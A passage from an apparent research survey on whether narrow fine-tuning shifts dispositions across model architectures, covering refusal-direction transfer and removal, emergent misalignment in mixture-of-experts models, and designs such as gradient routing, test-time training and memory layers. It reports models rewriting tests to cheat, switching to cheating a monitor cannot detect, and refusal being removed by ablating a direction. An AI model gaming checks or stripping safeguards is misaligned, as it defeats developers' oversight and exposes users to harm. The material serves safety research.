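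A perfect score leaves no room to compare the models in detail, so the researchers also used prompts whose wording makes harmless requests look harmful. For each of the eight categories, they fitted the probes and the rotation on the other seven and tested them on the one left out. Both probes averaged 0.95 and tended to score lower on the same categories. On the hardest category, Falcon Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the probe from Llama scored 0.75. This similarity is better evidence of a shared representation than the perfect score.

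### Does the shared direction control refusal?

A direction can distinguish harmful prompts without affecting how the model responds to them. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore estimated a refusal direction in Llama, rotated it into each of the other models and removed it from their activations. As a control, they removed a random direction rotated the same way.

| Target model | AUROC of Llama's probe | AUROC with mismatched pairs | Effect of removing Llama's refusal direction |
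|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba-7B (state-space) | 1.00 | 0.33 | Far fewer refusals; the random direction had no effect |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | 1.00 | 0.43 | Far fewer refusals, but the random direction had more than half as much effect |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | 1.00 | 0.52 | Very large at the Mamba layers, small and uncertain at the attention blocks |

Removing Llama's refusal direction from Falcon Mamba had about the same effect as removing Falcon Mamba's own. The RWKV-6 result is weaker evidence because many kinds of disturbance seem to disrupt that model's refusals. Like the Zamba2 result, it also comes from one version of one model.

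The removal test adds less independent evidence than it might seem. After the rotation, Llama's direction had a cosine of 0.998 with Falcon Mamba's own refusal direction, so removing one was almost the same as removing the other. The test confirms that Falcon Mamba has a direction that controls refusal and that the rotation maps Llama's direction onto it. Both could be true even if the models had little else in common. If harmful and harmless prompts differ strongly along one direction in each model, the best rotation will line up those two directions almost regardless of how the rest of the space is arranged.

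The map also included a mild form of stretching, because the researchers rescaled every coordinate to have the same spread before fitting the rotation. Without this step, the rotated direction had a cosine with Falcon Mamba's own direction of only 0.68 when it came from Llama and 0.35 when it came from Mistral, another transformer, and removing it barely changed how often the model refused. Rescaling is reasonable when two models use very different scales, but needing it means that a rotation alone doesn't align the raw activations.

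A model can recognise harmful prompts without refusing them. In Codestral Mamba, a state-space model for writing code, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00. But the model had received little safety training and rarely refused anything, and strengthening the direction garbled its text before making it refuse. The direction could control refusals only in models that had already learned to refuse, which fits the evidence that small changes mostly bring out existing behaviour.

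The shared representation also had a practical use. Bosco and Srinivasan compared a detector carried over from Llama with one trained on a few labelled prompts in Falcon Mamba. On a kind of harm that neither had seen, the detector from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the one trained in Falcon Mamba caught 62.8%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. A developer who moves to a new architecture might therefore be able to keep some of the old model's monitoring tools, after fitting a map between the two models.

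### Where to estimate the direction

The main difference Bosco and Srinivasan found between architectures was where they could estimate a useful refusal direction. They got the best results from a layer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. This output comes from the attention or feed-forward layer in a transformer, the state-space block in Falcon Mamba, and time-mix or channel-mix in RWKV-6.

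They checked this by strengthening refusal on prompts that tried to trick a model into answering harmful requests. Without intervention, Falcon Mamba gave a harmful answer to 98% of these prompts. Adding a direction estimated from the fresh output reduced this to 6%, whether they added it to the fresh output or to the residual stream. A direction estimated from the residual stream, added with the same strength, made the model's text break down into repetition.

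The residual stream may give a worse estimate of the useful direction because it contains everything earlier layers have added. Suppose earlier layers respond to the vocabulary of harmful prompts by adding (4, 0), and the current layer adds (0, 1), which leads to a refusal. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the stream is then (4, 1), whose cosine with the useful direction, (0, 1), is only 0.24. Strengthening this difference would mostly amplify the response to vocabulary.

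This is a difference of degree for some models. In Llama and Falcon Mamba, directions from the residual stream also reduced harmful answers at low strengths without damaging the text. Much of the earlier work on transformers used such directions. In RWKV-6, however, adding a vector four times as long as the stream did not change the rate of harmful answers.

Measuring architectures at different sites can also make them look more different than they are. Bosco and Srinivasan estimated the direction that a role-play prompt adds to a model's activations and compared it with the refusal direction. The cosine was −0.30 in Falcon Mamba and −0.49 in RWKV-6, both measured at the fresh output, but 0.65 in Llama and 0.74 in Mistral, two transformers measured in the residual stream. At the attention output, the cosine was close to zero in both transformers, so much of the apparent gap between architectures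 came from the choice of site.

Even at the right layer, a readable signal may not cause a behaviour. In Falcon Mamba, the step size Δ distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.95. But when researchers replaced it with a constant, the model still refused about as often.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Fine-tuning can make mixture-of-experts models broadly misaligned, including some much larger than the models in most other studies. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on either insecure or secure code. Each model then completed 240 sentences on subjects such as power, violence and deception, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than after secure code, in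 two runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Type | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mixture of experts | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Mixture of experts | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | Mixture of experts | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Standard transformer | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |

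Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly misaligned in both runs. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but they are also much larger than the largest standard transformer in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, so the effects of size and architecture can't be separated. GPT-OSS-20B, a small mixture-of-experts model, scored 0.97 points higher for alignment after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which small mixture-of-experts models lost less of their safety training than standard ones did. They conclude that size matters more than architecture, which is plausible but untested at equal size. Their comparison counts all of a model's parameters, although a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them for each token.

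Training on bad medical advice lowered the alignment scores of all 12 models, and larger models' scores again fell more. As in the earlier comparisons of training data, the effects of obviously bad advice generalized more reliably than those of insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment from insecure code often appeared late. In both runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned. This seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that shorter training mostly weakens a lesson without making it narrower. But they trained on bad advice, and when Schreiber and Goldstein used medical advice, they couldn't find a stopping point that both preserved 90% of the learning and avoided misalignment. The disagreement may come from the training data more than the architecture.

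Mixture-of-experts models also have a direction that can be used to steer refusal. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found one in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. They then tested whether a direction from a single expert could replace the one for the whole layer. The single-expert direction recovered 78% of the effect on average when they could choose the layer and token at which to estimate it, but only 54% when they had to use the same layer and token as for the whole-layer direction.

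So a disposition can be partly concentrated in individual experts without being contained entirely in any one of them. The router's choices were a poor guide to which experts mattered. Marbut and colleagues found that the experts that received harmful prompts more often than harmless ones didn't reliably provide the best directions.

Their experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone edited one expert's weights. They subtracted the expert's direction in proportion to the probability the router gave that expert, even for tokens the router had sent to other experts. Editing the expert's weights wouldn't affect those tokens, so the effect might be narrower.

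Weight changes may also transfer between related mixture-of-experts models if their experts are matched first. The order of the experts in a layer is arbitrary, like the order of hidden units. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) describes a method that reorders the experts and then matches the hidden units within each pair of matched experts. With this method, the loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights of fine-tuned models.

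### Diffusion language models

There seems to be no published study of whether the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread in diffusion language models. The available evidence again concerns refusal and activations. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that removing a single direction from the activations almost eliminated refusals in two versions of LLaDA. A direction estimated from English prompts also worked on Chinese prompts, and vice versa.

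In an ordinary language model, each token attends only to earlier ones, so tokens that come before the user's request can't contain information about it. LLaDA's attention runs in both directions, which lets those tokens carry information about the request. Shnaidman and colleagues estimated a refusal direction from them, and it worked nearly as well as one estimated from the end of the prompt.

Intervening during the first few denoising steps produced most of the effect. Intervening only in the last few had little effect, presumably because the kind of answer was already set by then. A weight edit acts at every step, including the early ones, so this result gives no reason to expect diffusion models to be less sensitive to weight edits.

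Shnaidman and colleagues also copied LLaDA's refusal direction into Llama-3-8B, where it had no effect. They concluded that representations of safety depend on the architecture. But they didn't fit a map between the models, and there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates. Bosco and Srinivasan found a cosine of only 0.01 between the refusal directions of their source and target models before fitting a map. Copying a direction between two unrelated transformers would probably have failed too, so this result is weak evidence about diffusion.

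### Architecture or data?

These models may behave similarly because of what they learned rather than anything their architectures share. Developers train most language models largely on public web text and then teach them to refuse similar kinds of request. In web text, someone who gives reckless medical advice may often be reckless about money too. Any network that predicts the text well could learn this link and later apply what it is taught about one subject to the other.

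Some models share initial weights as well as training data. *DiffuGuard* (2025) notes that the developers of the diffusion model LLaDA trained it from scratch, whereas those of Dream, another diffusion model, started from the weights of an ordinary language model. If Dream had the same dispositions as a transformer, it might have inherited them from those weights.

Huh and colleagues proposed a broader explanation in 2024, the "platonic representation hypothesis". It holds that networks converge on similar representations as they become more capable, because they are all modelling the same world. Bosco and Srinivasan present their removal tests as causal evidence for the hypothesis, since previous support had been correlational. The tests show that the matching direction affects behaviour, but they don't explain why the models match. The result would be the same whether the models had converged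 on the structure of the world or had learned to imitate the same texts. Convergence also isn't guaranteed. Yang and Park's small transformers had the same design and data but formed internal maps of very different quality.

Whether successor models behave the same way depends on why dispositions spread. If the cause is the training text, a new architecture trained on similar text will probably behave like the old one, while a transformer trained on very different text might not. If the cause is the architecture, changing the text won't make much difference.

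Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the text and the architecture independently. They could write texts attributed to many fictional authors, each of whom gives advice on several subjects. In the "linked" version, an author who gives bad medical advice also gives bad advice on everything else. In the "shuffled" version, they would reassign the same passages among authors, so the total amount of bad advice stays the same but the quality of an author's medical advice no longer predicts the quality of their other advice.

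They would then train transformers and state-space models of equal size on each version, fine-tune all of them on the same bad medical advice and compare how far it spreads at equal in-domain rates. The explanations predict different results:

| Cause of the spread | Transformer, linked text | Transformer, shuffled text | State-space model, linked text | State-space model, shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
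| Links in the training text | Broad | Narrow | Broad | Narrow |
| The transformer's design | Broad | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
| Something both share, such as gradient descent | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad |

The results from Falcon Mamba already count against the second row, but we can't use existing models to distinguish the first row from the third because all of them learned from text with such links. The result could also be mixed. For example, shuffling the text might reduce the spread without eliminating it.

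Each combination would need several training runs because Yang and Park's results varied so much between random seeds, but this should be practical with small networks. The researchers could also fit rotations between the resulting models. If the text determines the representation, a transformer trained on linked text should match a state-space model trained on linked text better than it matches a transformer trained on shuffled text. This comparison would need a harder test than recognising obviously harmful prompts, because nearly every correctly matched pair of models already scores 1.00 on that task.

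## What would a future architecture need to break the pattern?

Four features of current networks seem to let a small weight change shift a disposition. We can't fine-tune a future architecture yet, but we can ask whether its design would keep those features. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 change one or two of them. Researchers have mostly tested these designs on knowledge and skills, so predictions about dispositions are largely inferences.

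### Four conditions

The pattern depends on **shared weights**, meaning that the same weights process both medical and cooking questions. In a lookup table with a separate entry for every question, changing one entry would leave the other answers unchanged. But such a table couldn't answer a question it didn't contain, so a useful model can't give up shared weights entirely.

The pattern also depends on spare parameters. A model has far more parameters than there are fine-tuning examples, so many weight changes would fit the examples, and gradient descent finds a small one that often affects behaviour broadly. Unintended changes would be less likely if varied examples determined the model's behaviour on every topic. Training fewer numbers doesn't have the same effect. TinyLoRA fitted 13 numbers to a whole set of maths problems, but those numbers altered matrices throughout the model, so nothing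 confined the change to maths. A method other than gradient descent might also produce a narrower change, as when Claude Fable 5.1 made direct edits that worked in only one prompt format.

A **shared channel** carries general features, such as carelessness, to many parts of the network. In current models, this channel is the residual stream. If each component passed its output to only a few others, a vector added in one place would affect only those components. If the channel carried only topic-specific features, an edit could still reach the whole network, but it would have no general feature to strengthen.

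Finally, **dispositions are stored in the weights**. If a model's tendencies depended mainly on a memory that changed while the model ran, small weight edits would affect them less, and small changes to the memory might affect them more.

### Training that updates only chosen parts

Gradient routing makes weights less widely shared. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which lets the model compute its output as usual but controls which parts each training example can change. In its simplest form, the update for an example *x*₁ is

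Δ*w* = −η *m*(*x*₁) ⊙ *g*(*x*₁)

where *g* is the gradient of the loss, *m* is a list of ones and zeros that depends on the example's label, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Suppose a network has two parts with one weight each. The gradient is (3, 1) for a harmful example and (3, 0.5) for an ordinary one, so their inner product is 9.5. If training on the harmful example can change only the second part, its update becomes proportional to (0, 1), and the inner product falls to 0.5. Ordinary inputs still pass through the second part, so some spillover remains until the developer deletes that part after training.

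*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by cheating. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle where it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. The model had two adapters, called "retain" and "forget". When a monitor caught the model cheating, that answer updated only the forget adapter, which the researchers removed after training.

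The monitor could detect only one kind of cheating. When the researchers used it to penalise the model, the model switched to another kind in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, the model used the detectable kind in up to 38% of its answers during training. After the researchers removed the forget adapter, it cheated in 1.6% of its answers, compared with 4.7% before training.

Ward and colleagues also tested whether what the forget adapter learned generalized to programming problems outside the training set. The table shows how often the model cheated on those problems.

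| Model | LeetCode problems | HumanEval problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Both adapters active | 39.6% | 8.7% |
| Forget adapter removed | 9.9% | 1.2% |

On LeetCode, the model mostly cheated by copying the expected answers from the visible tests into its program, which had been impossible in the training puzzle. The results varied widely between training runs, especially on HumanEval. In four of five prompt formats less like the training format, the cheating rate stayed within about two points of the original model's. Directing the disposition to cheat into a separate adapter made it removable, but didn't stop it from spreading to a new form of cheating while the adapter was active.

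A removed disposition might also be harder to bring back. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and directed articles about biology to one attention head and 64 feed-forward units in each block. After they deleted these parts, the model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to match an ordinary model on biology, as did a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had lost its knowledge of biology through a standard unlearning method needed only 50. If dispositions behaved like this, a small edit could no longer bring out a removed one, and an attacker would have to teach it to the model again.

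But dispositions would probably be harder to isolate than biology, for the same reason that they are harder to filter out of training text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with separate modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. They don't know whether later assistant training would preserve this separation, and they warn that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

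Modules can still isolate much of a model's knowledge of a subject when labels are incomplete. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, removing a module left the model with about as much knowledge of the removed subjects as an ordinary model has after 60% of its training. Filtering out the labelled data instead left a model with about as much as an ordinary one has after 85%. They think this is because once a module specialises in a subject, unlabelled examples on that subject mostly update the same module. Shilov and colleagues found direct evidence of this in a smaller model, where unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the parts reserved for Spanish than English text did.

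This tendency to collect related material also shows why a change confined to a few weights can still have broad effects. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed there. Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California.

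A module for honesty would have to act on every topic to be useful, so even a small edit to it could make the model dishonest everywhere. It might make honesty easier to monitor and repair, but also easier to attack. The masks apply only during the developer's own training, so anyone with the weights could later fine-tune the whole model without them, and the usual spillover through shared weights should then return.

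### Weights that change while the model runs

In test-time training, a model keeps learning as it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) gives the basic rule:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(*W*ₜ₋₁)

The model predicts a token, compares the prediction with the actual token and uses the loss to update its weights. Weights that change this way are called fast weights. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the model instead calculates an update directly from stored activations and applies it before starting its answer.

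Titans, a family of models from Google, gives the changing weights to a separate memory network. In Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, the memory *M* follows

*S*ₜ = ηₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

The gradient is large when the input is surprising, and *S* carries some of that surprise forward, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. A decay mechanism gradually clears older content. Attention handles recent tokens, and another set of parameters stays fixed while the model runs. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) goes further, describing a model as several learning problems inside one another and introducing Hope, which combines a self-modifying network with a system of memories.

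These designs allow some of a model's dispositions to be stored in weights that change from one conversation to the next. But the model still updates these fast weights with gradients and uses the same ones for whatever topic comes next. Ordinary reading could therefore act like a small fine-tuning run. For example, a long document full of careless medical advice might make the model more careless about money later in the same conversation.

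Decay would limit this effect. If the memory lost 1% of its content with each token, 37% of a change would remain after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. But in Titans, the model adjusts its memory according to the input, so an important change could last much longer. The details are hard to check because *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

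Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, studied ordinary transformers and found that even the mildest test-time updates weakened refusals in several smaller models but barely affected models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. A model designed for such updates might be more stable with some form of tamper-resistant training, though that could fail when real updates differ from those simulated in training.

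If a model keeps its updates permanently, small shifts can accumulate. After 100 updates of equal size in unrelated directions, a disposition will typically have moved ten times as far as after one, but if all the updates point the same way, it will have moved 100 times as far. The size of each update may therefore matter less than whether the updates point the same way.

In practice, fine-tuning seems to shift some behaviors more than others. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment as models learned new tasks and found that safety, factual accuracy and controllability were often among the most vulnerable. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest shifts, which also accumulated fastest, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers caused smaller ones. Penalizing departures from the original model's predictions removed only some of the drift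 from supervised fine-tuning.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026) proposes treating alignment as repeated work, with a loss that rewards current preferences and penalises departures from behaviour that people have already approved. Leaving out an optional memory term, this is

*L* = *L*(current preferences) + λ*R*(current behaviour, approved behaviour)

A larger λ should slow the drift but make it harder to correct a disposition that turns out to be bad. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* adds that a model must stay inside its safety basin throughout training, not just at the end. A single safety test before release can't show that a model that never stops learning will stay there.

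### Memory outside the network

Another approach is to keep some of what a model learns outside its main weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trains a model to look up specific facts, such as dates and names, in a database. Common knowledge stays in the weights because it is useful in many contexts. A developer can then correct a fact by editing the database, which should have little effect on unrelated answers.

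Dispositions probably wouldn't move to the database. According to *Co-LMLM* (2026), the first version could store only facts that fit a subject-relation-object form, such as "Australia, capital, Canberra". A tendency to give careless advice doesn't fit this form, and because it affects many contexts, the model would likely keep it in its weights. Factual edits would therefore probably become narrower, while dispositions would remain about as easy to shift.

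Other systems put the new knowledge in a second trained network. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) freezes the language model and trains a memory network that turns one of the model's internal vectors into scores for the next token. In *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), a router sets how much weight the frozen model and each of two trained memories get for each token. Newly added facts go into a separate store.

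Freezing the main weights isn't enough to prevent a broad shift, because LoRA also freezes them and LoRA adapters can still produce emergent misalignment. A memory network that only adjusts the final scores has less access to the shared channel than an adapter, but it can still favour certain words on every topic, and a few different words can redirect a whole answer. Such a memory is likely to have narrow effects only if it stays inactive on unrelated inputs. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) points out that the influence of modules attached inside the model still passes through the model's attention and other computations.

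Memory layers are a compromise between separate storage and ordinary weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million memory slots, only a few of which are used for each token. After they taught the model 1,000 new facts, its score on a different set of questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% when they trained only selected slots.

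To select the slots, the researchers ranked them by

score = *u* × log[(*B* + 1)/(*b* + 1)]

where *u* is a slot's share of all memory use in the current batch of text, *B* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and *b* is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of current use and the sample has 1,000 batches. A slot that appears in 9 of them scores 0.046, while one that appears in 999 scores about 0.00001. Training therefore changes slots that are specific to the new fact and leaves widely used slots alone.

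Forgetting returned when the researchers skipped this selection and trained every slot that the new facts used, probably because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. A disposition is likely to depend on widely used slots too. If so, learning new facts by training only the selected slots should rarely disturb a disposition by accident, but someone who deliberately trained the widely used slots might still shift it on many topics. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models and also reports little forgetting, so the approach doesn't require a completely new model.

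A memory made of text can also influence dispositions. *ContextEcho* (2026) gave 23 leading models long coding sessions to continue and measured changes in their persona, such as their tone and how they described themselves. The change was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models, on a scale where the largest change was 1.00. Replacing the history with a shorter version, as many coding assistants do when a session becomes too long, did not reliably reverse the change. These results show that a model's tendencies already depend partly on its context, but not how far a model drifts in response to its own writing, because the sessions came from other systems. For a successor with a permanent record of its work, editing that record might become as important as editing its weights.

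### Looping before answering

Looped models reuse the same layers several times before they produce a word. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), each loop computes

*h*⁽ᵗ⁾ = *f*(*E* + *h*⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

where *f* is the language model, *E* is a set of learned vectors and *h* is the hidden state that the model refines. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) also feeds each loop's estimate of the final result into the next one. This can replace some written reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that for any ordinary transformer there is a slightly larger looped one that can reproduce *m* steps of its written reasoning in *m* loops.

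Looping shares weights more widely, because the same layers serve many stages of a computation as well as many topics. Huginn-0125, which *LoopCD* (2026) uses as its main example, has two initial layers, four layers that it repeats 32 times and two final layers. It performs 132 layer computations with eight layers of weights, and an edit to a repeated layer acts 32 times.

Whether the effect builds up depends on what the loop does with it. Suppose an edit adds *b* to a direction in every loop, and the layers multiply whatever is already there by *a*. After 32 loops, the total is

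*b*(1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*³¹)

| Multiplier *a* | Total effect after 32 loops |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2*b* |
| 0.9 | 9.7*b* |
| 1 | 32*b* |
| 1.1 | 201*b* |

If the hidden state carries a disposition forward with little loss, a much smaller edit could be enough to shift it. If each loop instead pulls the hidden state back towards a stable value, looping adds little to the edit's effect. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) notes that the hidden state the layers receive keeps changing, so the layers may also do different things in different loops, and an edit might take effect in only a few of them. Researchers could test these possibilities by applying an edit in one loop at a time and comparing the results with an edit that acts in all of them. They would have to measure final answers as well as hidden states, which don't always form a readable chain of reasoning.

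### Does efficient learning require broad dispositions?

The main argument that the pattern will persist is that any efficient learner reuses features. Suppose a model needs to represent 50 character traits across 1,000 topics. Storing every combination would take 50,000 features, but storing the traits and topics separately would take only 1,050. Separate storage also lets the model apply what it learns about an author on one topic to all the others, which is how narrow training could change its behavior broadly.

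*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is more stable than the narrow form and fits the training examples with a lower loss. They also argue that it has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. If they are right, changing the architecture may not help much as long as successors learn from similar text. The forget adapter in Ward and colleagues' experiment fits this view, because what it learned carried over to a new kind of cheating. But it mostly didn't carry over to less familiar prompt formats, so reusing features doesn't guarantee a broad disposition.

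The argument also has a gap, because a model can use a general feature on every topic without every training example changing it. The memory-layer experiment shows this for knowledge, since the model learned new facts while its widely used slots stayed fixed. A similar design could protect a disposition by freezing the weights that support it, if the developer could find those weights and changes to the others couldn't produce the same shift. Both conditions are hard to meet. When Nadaf kept fine-tuning updates out of the suspected persona directions, the model became misaligned just as often.

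Protecting a model's dispositions from small weight changes would also make it harder for developers to improve them. Developers want to make a model more honest on all topics without training it on each one, but any mechanism that allows this could also be used to make the model less honest. A company that keeps its weights private could reserve the mechanism for itself and let customers train only narrow modules. If the weights are open, anyone who downloads the model can change any part of it.

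The best case for modularity comes from another experiment by Ward and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding work, many of which contained cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating records and directed those to a removable adapter. With the adapter removed, the model never cheated on 99 new tasks, even when a prompt told it to. Given the same prompt, the original model and one trained only on honest records each cheated on roughly 30% of the tasks. The result comes from one training run, and Ward and colleagues note that ignoring an explicit instruction isn't always desirable. Still, the experiment suggests that modular training can make a disposition harder to elicit than removing the bad examples does.

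However, the researchers knew in advance which behaviour they wanted to isolate. Emergent misalignment is harder to isolate this way because the developer may not realise that the examples teach anything beyond a narrow task. A modular architecture would have to separate the broad lesson from the narrow one without a label for either.

Continual learning challenges the pattern by making dispositions less permanent. A model that updates itself could drift away from a harmful tendency as well as towards one. Continual updates wouldn't make the model less sensitive to small changes, and the persona shifts in *ContextEcho* suggest that some drift can happen even with fixed weights. An architecture with modular parts and continual updates might confine most new facts to separate memories while its general dispositions kept changing.

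Researchers could test each of these designs by training it and a similar transformer on bad medical advice until both give such advice equally often, then comparing how much their behavior changes outside medicine. They would need to run the test once with the design's protections active and again with every weight open to training. If the change stayed within medicine only when the protections were active, the protection would come from the rules for updating the model. If it stayed within medicine both times, the architecture itself would be a much better candidate for breaking the pattern.
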